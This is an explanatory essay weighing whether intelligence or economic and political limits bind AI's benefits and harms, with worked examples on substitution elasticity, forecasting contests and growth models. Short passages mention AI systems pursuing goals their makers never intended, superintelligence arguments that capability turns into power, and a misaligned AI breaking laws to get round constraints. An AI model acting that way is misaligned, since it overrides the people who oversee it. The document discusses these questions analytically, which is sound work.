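# Is intelligence or economics and politics the bottleneck on harm from AI, and how much value would AGI add?

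## What would it mean for intelligence, or for economics and politics, to be the bottleneck?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as skilled people do it. Several companies are racing to build it, and people who expect them to succeed often expect wealth and danger to rise steeply afterwards. Others think the scarcer inputs are money, materials, physical work, legal permission and political power, which limit most of what people want to do, including much of what the worst people want to do. The two sides disagree about which input is the bottleneck. A bottleneck, which economists also call a binding constraint, is the input that would change the outcome most if it increased while the others stayed the same.

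The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2025) makes the sceptical case in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. An engineer at a leading AI firm had told an audience that AGI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that we already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay the higher charges a new system brings. The water authority's unionised staff fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners object to crews tearing up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed groups also buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes. He writes that a superintelligent machine, meaning one that thinks better than any human, might understand all this and still have no way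 of overcoming it.

Fukuyama argues that a lack of cognitive ability cannot be what holds back economic growth, because people collectively have more of it today than ever before. He points instead to finite land, water and energy, the slow process of building a prototype and watching it fail, and politics. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive, and he expects large productivity gains from AI. But he doubts that rich economies will grow by 10, 15 or 20 per cent a year, when 2 to 3 per cent counts as substantial now.

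The water example establishes only that knowledge of water engineering would not help city X. Even if politics is the obstacle, intelligence could still help. Fukuyama says the city lacks an implementation plan, and a plan is partly a product of thought. Somebody has to work out a tariff that poor households will tolerate, or a deal that the union will sign, and some people are much better at this than others. Perhaps no plan, however clever, would get past men with guns.

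### Planes, pilots and fuel

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the question more generally in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows from economics the idea of a marginal return, the extra output from a little more of one input. The marginal return to intelligence is how much better a task goes when whoever does it becomes somewhat smarter and nothing else changes. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

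Some invented numbers make the point sharper. Suppose that each flight uses up one pilot's day, one plane's day and one load of fuel.

| Pilots | Planes | Fuel loads | Flights per day | What would add a flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 | one more pilot |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 10 | one more plane |
| 20 | 25 | 12 | 12 | one more fuel load |

When the air force has six pilots and ten planes, pilots are the bottleneck. But increasing the number of pilots from six to twenty adds only two-thirds more flights, because there are ten planes. With a hundred planes and a hundred loads of fuel, the same hiring would have more than tripled flights. So showing that intelligence is today's bottleneck doesn't show that AGI would add much. That depends on how much intelligence can increase before something else runs short. The opposite mistake is to conclude from twenty pilots and ten planes that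 extra pilots are worthless, when they would add flights once the air force bought enough planes and fuel.

Whether intelligence or politics is the bottleneck therefore depends on the task and the date. Amodei gives different answers for different tasks. He thinks inventing technologies has high returns to intelligence, but he is less confident about economic development in poor countries, where he expects corruption and weak institutions to get in the way. He also argues that a constraint which is hard in the short run may soften later. Treating malaria takes a working health service that can reach patients every time they catch it. A vaccine that people need only once would require much less of that service, so the health ministry's weakness would matter less even if nobody reformed it. Something similar could happen with water if cheap treatment in the home made the new mains less necessary,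 though that is speculation, and Fukuyama's armed sellers might oppose home treatment too.

### Complements and substitutes

Planes and pilots are complements because more of one is of little use without more of the other. Substitutes can replace each other, as a drone can replace a piloted plane. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives lesson plans and teachers as an everyday example of complements. AI can write excellent lesson plans, but pupils still benefit enormously from a teacher in the room, and school districts that taught remotely during the COVID pandemic had significantly worse results.

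Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. In the air force example σ is zero, because no number of pilots can make up for a missing plane. The higher σ is, the less a shortage of any one input matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research: whether computing power, data or human labour will hold it back depends on how easily those inputs can replace one another.

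Even with data, it is hard to tell which case we are in. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between researchers' labour and computing power at four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. If the two are substitutes, AI systems that do research could keep improving AI without many more chips. They are strong substitutes in the paper's baseline model, but strong complements, with σ near zero, in an alternative model that allows for the growing scale of experiments at the frontier. The sample is only four firms, and a reasonable change of assumption reverses the result. People who say confidently that intelligence is, or is not, the bottleneck are usually assuming a value of σ without saying so.

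### Capability and power

"Intelligence" can also mean either capability or power, and the two should be distinguished. Capability is what a system can do in principle, while power is what it can bring about in the world, given its access, resources and opponents. In Fukuyama's city, the water engineer has the capability, but the water sellers have much of the power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew this distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI.

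Definitions of AGI often include some power as well as intelligence. Amodei dislikes the term and writes of "powerful AI", which is a higher bar: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but by his definition it has internet access and can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. An equally intelligent system without those permissions would do far less good or harm. Amodei and Fukuyama disagree about what such a machine could achieve partly because they imagine it having different amounts of access.

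### What a harm requires

Harms have inputs too. For someone to do serious deliberate harm, six things have to come together:

- an actor with a motive, who may be a person, a firm, a government or, in some scenarios, an AI system itself;
- know-how, including tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down;
- access to tools and materials;
- money and labour;
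- an exposed target;
- a failure of defence.

AI directly supplies the part of know-how that can be put into words and pictures. Where the whole job happens on a computer, it can also supply the labour. It contributes to the rest mostly indirectly. It cannot provide a chemical, but it may help someone find a supplier, raise money by fraud or spot a weakness in a target. It can help defenders in the same ways.

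Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the know-how right, then a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, then a 50% chance of getting past the defences. The overall chance of success is 1%. If AI makes the know-how certain, that chance rises to 10%, and better advice can't raise it further. If the attacker had started with an 80% chance of getting the know-how right, the same AI would have raised the overall chance only from 8% to 10%. Researchers call this improvement uplift and measure it against the next best help, such as a search engine or a textbook. Its size depends on how scarce know-how was to begin with and on whether the other steps stay as hard as they were.

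Motive has to be considered separately from skill, because the people who have one often lack the other. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable temperament and a promising career to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers at random usually has none of these. He worries that AI would give the second person the first person's ability. He thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out such an attack may still not try, since it might take months of patience and could well infect the attacker, but he calls that "very flimsy protection". This is a judgement about how rare a motive is, which a smarter model does not settle.

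### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about bottlenecks tend to slide between these:

- Economic and political barriers limit AI's benefits.
- Economic and political barriers limit AI's harms.
- Economic and political forces cause the harms.

Evidence about what limits AI's economic value is often not evidence about what limits its harm. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all restrain how doctors use AI, but the threat of a malpractice suit wouldn't deter a poisoner. AI could therefore bring slow growth and fast-rising danger. The reverse is also possible, if police and scarce materials hold attackers back while law-abiding firms, which have capital and legal access, make quick gains.

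A barrier that defeats 99 of every 100 attempts to use AI to run hospitals better would block nearly all the benefit. If the attempts were attacks that could each kill a million people, the one that got through would still be a catastrophe. Amodei makes a related point about the wish to kill as many people as possible, which, however rare, "only has to materialize once". The argument is weaker for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, because stopping 99 of every 100 attempts would prevent nearly all the harm.

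The claim about causes is separate from the claim about barriers. Anthropic runs filters that block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei reports that on some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of serving users. A rival that drops its filters saves that money, while the public bears the risk. Someone could accept that competition does this kind of damage and still deny that barriers slow AI much, since competition also pushes AI quickly into use. Someone could also accept that barriers slow AI a great deal but think the worst danger has little to do with markets or governments, because it comes from AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

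The cause of a harm can also differ from the bottleneck on it. Amodei writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. The cause of repression would be a ruler's ambition, which is political, but the bottleneck would be a shortage of obedient labour, which AI might relieve. Better AI could then make the problem much worse even though its cause is political.

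### Two camps

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known statement of the view that the limits lie outside the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates it as a claim about a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. They say that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They divide the chain into stages, which Narayanan illustrates in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*: researchers invent a method such as the large language model, a company turns it into a product such as a code editor, early users build simple apps with it, and eventually whole organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are enormous and obvious.

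A "normal" technology can still have large effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Their forecast that these effects will be slow does not depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. They separate this economic argument from their safety argument, which is that people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They say a reader can coherently accept either argument without the other.

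The thesis that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the AI mixes a description with a recommendation, and a limit that should exist doesn't restrain anyone until it does exist. Development and deployment are also harder to separate than the thesis suggests. Amodei says that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, so a laboratory may use a system for important work long before any customer sees it.

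Others expect intelligence to overcome the other limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill us all, hold that small intellectual advantages turn into large practical ones and compound quickly. Their companion page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* roughly estimates how fast an AI could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so even if imitating one neuron firing took a thousand transistor operations, an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They say they are not predicting how many operations it would take. Even if the estimate is right, it only concerns capability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in the book that capability would lead to power, which critics dispute. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi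 (2026) mock a broader habit among writers on AGI of treating it as the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve the dross of human institutions and leave only progress.

Amodei agrees only partly with Yudkowsky and Soares. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, but he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little. He thinks a lack of other inputs will limit intelligence heavily at first, and that intelligence will then get around more and more of these limits, though never the laws of physics. He sells AI for a living, which is a reason for some caution about his optimism. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI can itself help to produce the missing inputs. They think that no improvement in an AI's design will remove the external limits, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In a footnote,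 they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do learn to improve themselves.

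## How much does more intelligence help when nothing else changes?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses the term "marginal return to intelligence" for the benefit of being smarter, as distinct from being faster or more numerous. A smarter mind draws better conclusions from the same evidence, a faster mind reaches the same conclusions sooner, and more minds can work on more problems at once. Amodei's "powerful AI" has all three advantages, so his forecasts for it aren't about smartness alone.

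### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, one of which is the speed of the outside world. Cells can take days to grow, animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years. Scientists also have to run many experiments in sequence, because each builds on the last. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each taking 30 days in the laboratory and 7 days of thought, for a total of 370 days. A mind that thought instantly would cut this to 300 days. A smarter scientist who chose better experiments and needed only five would finish in 185 days. Hiring more scientists would save no time unless some of the experiments could run side by side.

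More intelligence also helps less when data is scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. His third limit is complexity. The paths of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity are usually chaotic, and he thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

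Laws, habits and the behaviour of governments also limit what more intelligence can achieve. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, which work well technically but have had much less impact than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear. He says that an aligned AI, meaning one that has the goals people intend it to have, would not break laws or hurt people to get round these constraints. Because a criminal or an AI with other goals might do so, the constraints probably slow the benefits of AI more than the harms.

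The last limit is physics. Nothing travels faster than light, chips can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei hopes that intelligence will get around the other limits, largely through new methods. A clever biologist might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Better science could make clinical trials smaller or less necessary, and somebody could persuade a government to simplify the rules. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He also thinks "a lot more talented, creative researchers" could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

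He gives three reasons. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many successful projects were scrappy and poorly funded. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. For example, the gene-editing technique CRISPR came from a part of the bacterial immune system. He says scientists had known about that part since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used to edit genes.

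These reasons are suggestive but not strong. A scientist who has made one big discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second discovery easier whether or not the first was luck. Much of the delay in understanding CRISPR was due to a lack of data. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they only worked out in the mid-2000s that these belonged to an immune system, after comparing them with viral DNA in databases that had taken years to fill. Amodei's tenfold estimate is for researchers who are both better and more numerous, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better researchers.

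Other people think Dario Amodei is too cautious. He assumes that even if AI learns to improve itself, the effect will be smaller than you might imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence fall. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* replies that, for most of the bottlenecks he describes, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided. That is fair, but it isn't evidence that they can be.

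### Does intelligence itself have a ceiling?

Most of Amodei's limits lie outside the mind, but François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues that intelligence itself has a maximum. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet drew the more controversial conclusion that if intelligence is a conversion ratio, it has an optimum. (The economics writer Noah Smith quotes the posts at length in a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion.) Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes hardly any difference.

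A guessing game shows how this could be true. One player picks a whole number from one to a million, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Guessing one number at a time takes about half a million questions on average, while halving the range each time never takes more than 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. No player, however intelligent, can guarantee finding the number in 19. More intelligence therefore helps a lot until the player thinks of halving the range, and then it stops helping. A faster player would finish sooner, and a thousand copies of the player could play a thousand games at once. A player who knew which numbers people tend to pick would also need fewer questions on average, but learning that takes data.

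The disagreement is about how close people already are to the optimum. Chollet concedes that even smart individuals aren't quite there. He also expects machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these from external tools. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. There may be little room for anyone to be better than that at choosing lunch.

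Even if Chollet is right, his ceiling applies only to learning from evidence. A mathematical proof needs no new evidence because it follows from known axioms, and the hard part is finding it among an enormous number of dead ends. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. Coding is similar, since a programmer can usually check an answer by running it. AI seems to have a lot of room to exceed human ability in tasks like these.

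### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many other tasks leave little room for improvement, because their outcomes are partly random. Even the best possible forecaster would make some error, which they call "irreducible error". They think people are already close to that limit in many areas, including some that are prominent in hopes and fears about AI.

This can be made exact with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose that an event has probability *p* given everything the forecaster could know, and that the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

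*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster controls only the second term. If the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A forecaster who said 70% would still have an expected score of 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect predict that the second term is already small for trained people.

But *p* depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who has read a reliable local poll has a different *p* from someone who hasn't, and an error that looks irreducible to a person with a week to spare may be reducible for a machine that reads every local newspaper. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can have AI do the reading. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it. They agree that machines beat people at chess because of speed, and that a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than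 defer to it. But they think speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

Chaos is the clearest case of a limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into huge errors about the future. Assume, for illustration, that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days, so it reaches the size *L* at which the forecast is useless after 2 log₂(*L*/*e*) days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely adds 2 log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Another 20 days would need another thousandfold improvement. If the forecaster already has a correct model of the atmosphere, being smarter, running faster or running more copies adds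 no days without better measurements.

Real weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Models of the atmosphere are imperfect, so better thinking could still improve forecasts within that limit. A smart engineer could also design better satellites, though that means collecting new data. We can still know a lot of useful things about a chaotic system. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and an architect can design a roof without knowing when it will rain.

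### Can AI forecast better than people?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor used their claim to predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, events they call 80% likely happen only 60% of the time.

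Forecasting is a good test because contests can show who does it better. Live contests are better evidence than tests on past events, because a model may already have read the answers to the latter. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust several earlier claims that AI had caught up. From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a live contest between ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI bots on 99 shared questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

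| Kind of question | Bot team, April–June 2025 | Bot team, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All questions | −20.0 | −1.3 |

The bots had nearly caught up with the Pros in less than a year. The 95% confidence interval for the overall 2026 score runs from −4.9 to +2.4, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for the Pros or a small one for the bots. The samples for each kind of question are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in 2026. Individually, the Pros still looked stronger, since nine of the ten outscored every bot.

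The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, is open to both people and bots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, but a bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. The Hindustan Times says that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

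Winning one Cup doesn't prove superiority, because luck matters a lot over so few questions, the human entrants may not be the world's best, and the contest lasts only four months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 analysis, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, points the same way but has bigger problems. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and conflict statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The analysis found no statistically significant difference between the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), which does not establish that they are equally accurate. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions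 in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with today's AI. It plans to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams. A forecaster can also score very well by copying the market without adding any information, and Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

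Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked which forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were shown. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on these questions therefore means that neither side clearly improved on the price it was shown. Market prices may already be close to the limit of what anyone can know, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or it may take many more questions to detect a small advantage.

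In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander considers whether there is a limit to how good forecasting can get. Daniel Reeves argues that the limit is low, based on a 2010 study he co-wrote in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to make matches unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, and that world events seem more predictable. In the sports data, smart forecasters improved on always saying 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus Pros improve on it by 0.13. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros still have an error of about 0.12. For all of that error to be irreducible, the questions would have to be about as uncertain on average as an event with an 86% chance of happening, and no one knows whether they are. Alexander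 guesses there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions on forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". On forecasting, "falsified" is premature, because a rough tie with the best people isn't meaningful outperformance. The bots' rapid progress doesn't show whether they will pull ahead, since they would have caught up whether or not they were about to hit a ceiling. Results over the next year or two will be more informative, and if AI stays level with the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right.

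Their claim that speed rarely matters has held up less well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that it can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If that account is right, AI has caught up with human forecasters by being faster, not smarter. It is also much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Far more people could therefore use good forecasts, even if the forecasts never improved.

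The contests also leave out the kinds of forecast that would help most with big decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. One such question is how one party's election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers have even less evidence on whether AI can predict the effects of a policy or events decades from now. The best human and AI forecasters have also both underestimated AI progress year after year.

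### What human differences can tell us

One way to judge how much intelligence helps is to see whether the most able people achieve much more than others. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military conscription test. Ability and pay rose together across most of the range. Above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about five-sixths of the population. The best-paid 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

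The finding doesn't show that extra intelligence stops helping at that level, because it gives the average ability of people at each level of pay, not the average pay of people at each level of ability. If luck and family connections put many moderately able men into the best-paid jobs, average ability would level off at the top of the pay scale even if every extra point on the test still raised a man's expected pay. Pay is also a poor measure of what somebody contributes.

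*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. It found similar declines in output per researcher in farming and medicine. This is good evidence that adding researchers brings falling returns, but it doesn't show what smarter researchers would achieve. Both camps can use the finding. Each added researcher contributes less than the last, but if steady progress needs ever more researchers, AI that adds millions of them could still matter a great deal.

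Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that comparisons among people are a poor guide to what a much smarter machine could do, and that the gap between chimpanzees and people is a better one. All humans have brains of nearly the same size and design, he reasons, so the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees depend on us for their survival.

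Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture. They say that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale, and that power is what matters. Modern people differ very little biologically from people who lived before advanced technology, but they can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have changed.

Both comparisons are sound but limited. A chimpanzee could not build technology even with a library, so people needed a certain level of intelligence before they could develop it. But prehistoric people had that intelligence and still needed tens of thousands of years and much trial and error to get from stone tools to aircraft. AI systems start with the knowledge people gained in that time. Neither comparison shows whether there is another threshold above the human level, past which a mind could use the same knowledge to do things people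 never could.

### Gains that don't need a smarter mind

Smith accepts that Chollet's ceiling may be real, but argues that AI could still hugely increase productivity by combining human-style thinking with what computers already do well.

One of Smith's arguments is about what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complex for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough to exploit. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human language and made little progress. Then language models learned to write like people, though nobody fully understands how. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulence or even economies might have similar patterns. If so, Chollet would be wrong to suppose that teams of people with ordinary computers can match AI, because people have to put what they know into words to share it. The idea is attractive but speculative. Language models had an enormous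 amount of text to learn from, but there have been far fewer wars and financial crises to study. Some of these systems may also simply be chaotic.

Smith also thinks AI could capture tacit knowledge. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have bumps no more than a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many employees. Chinese firms have a similar advantage in refining rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, after four decades of practice. Smith proposes that American refiners give their workers smart glasses and gloves and put sensors throughout their plants, so that AI could suggest many small improvements and learn from the results.

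Here AI would use its speed and its capacity for data, and it wouldn't have to be smarter than the workers. But sensors in an American plant record what American refiners do, and those refiners lack the Chinese tricks. The AI would have to rediscover the Chinese methods by experiment, and Smith himself expects many of the experiments to fail. The plant can run them only as fast as the chemistry allows, so Amodei's limit, the speed of the outside world, applies again. A firm that already had the skill, such as Zeiss, could record it much more directly, but would then risk having the recording stolen.

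Smith's simplest argument is that the supply of human minds depends on births, which are falling, while companies can run more copies of an AI whenever they build more data centres. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. Adding copies would work even if none were smarter than a capable person. But copies can't turn a valve or pour molten glass, so Smith's plan needs robots, which somebody also has to build and pay for.

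## How much would output rise if AI could do all thinking work?

AI that could think but not do physical work would still add value. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, GDP would rise by only about 18%. That figure depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. It also assumes that nothing else in the economy changes, which is hard to believe for more than a few years.

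### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a long list of tasks that must all be done. In farming, these include tilling the soil and planting the seed. People or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper, so the two are perfect substitutes within a task. The tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so tilling the soil well can't make up for planting no seed.

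If the economy produces the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of each task, total output in the simplest version is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

This is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because the exponents then become −1. For an economy with only two tasks, thinking and handling things, the formula becomes

1/Y = 1/thinking + 1/handling.

If there are 2 units each of thinking and handling, output is 1. Raising thinking to 20 units raises output to about 1.8, raising it to 200 raises output to 1.98, and infinite thinking raises output to exactly 2, because the thinking term shrinks to zero while the handling term stays the same. Output has a similar limit for any σ below 1, because a negative power of an enormous number is almost zero. If σ is 1 or above, there is no limit, and infinite output of one task would make total output infinite.

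The scarce tasks are the weak links. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) traces this idea to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The seals' failure destroyed the shuttle, and would have done so even if every other part had worked perfectly.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two other recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Those figures should be upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace workers with machines within a task. Spending on computers also suggests that σ is low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but computing's share of income in American private business is only about 3%, down from 4.3% around 2000. If computing could easily replace other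 inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

This is decent evidence that computing has complemented other work so far, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could also make the decisions that computers now leave to people. For example, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

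### The gain from infinite thinking

Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and that those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP. Write *r* for the exponent (σ−1)/σ, which is negative. Let T be the output of the tasks AI takes over, R the output of the remaining tasks, and *a* and *b* their weights. Then

Y^r = aT^r + bR^r.

In a competitive economy, each group's share of GDP equals its share of this sum, so bR^r equals (1 − s)Y^r. When T becomes infinite, aT^r vanishes and only bR^r is left. The new level of output, Y′, therefore satisfies

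(Y′)^r = (1 − s)Y^r.

Raising both sides to the power 1/r gives Jones and Tonetti's formula:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The answer depends only on σ and on *s*, the tasks' share of GDP today. Jones and Tonetti calculate it for software, which is about 2% of GDP, and then for all cognitive labour, which is anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so *s* for cognitive labour is one-third.

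| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The table has 19% where the paper has 18%, because 1.5 to the power 3/7 is 1.19. Conversable Economist gives 19% as the increase in output if AI replaced half of all economic inputs, but the increase would be about 35%.

Half is only a round number for the share of labour income that pays for cognitive work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites an estimate that 60% of workers could do their jobs from home at the height of the COVID pandemic. If 60% of labour income paid for cognitive work, *s* would be 0.4 and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 24%. As the table shows, σ matters far more. Even infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would multiply output by only 3.6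 if σ were 0.3, but by 20 if σ were 0.5.

These gains in the level of output are the most that smarter AI could add if everything else stayed the same. An AI ten times better than the first AGI would add almost nothing more.

### Putting the freed workers to use

Jones and Tonetti, who call these calculations warm-up exercises, derive the formula "assuming no other changes", which means that the people AI replaces never work again. In reality, many would look for other kinds of work, where workers would be scarce.

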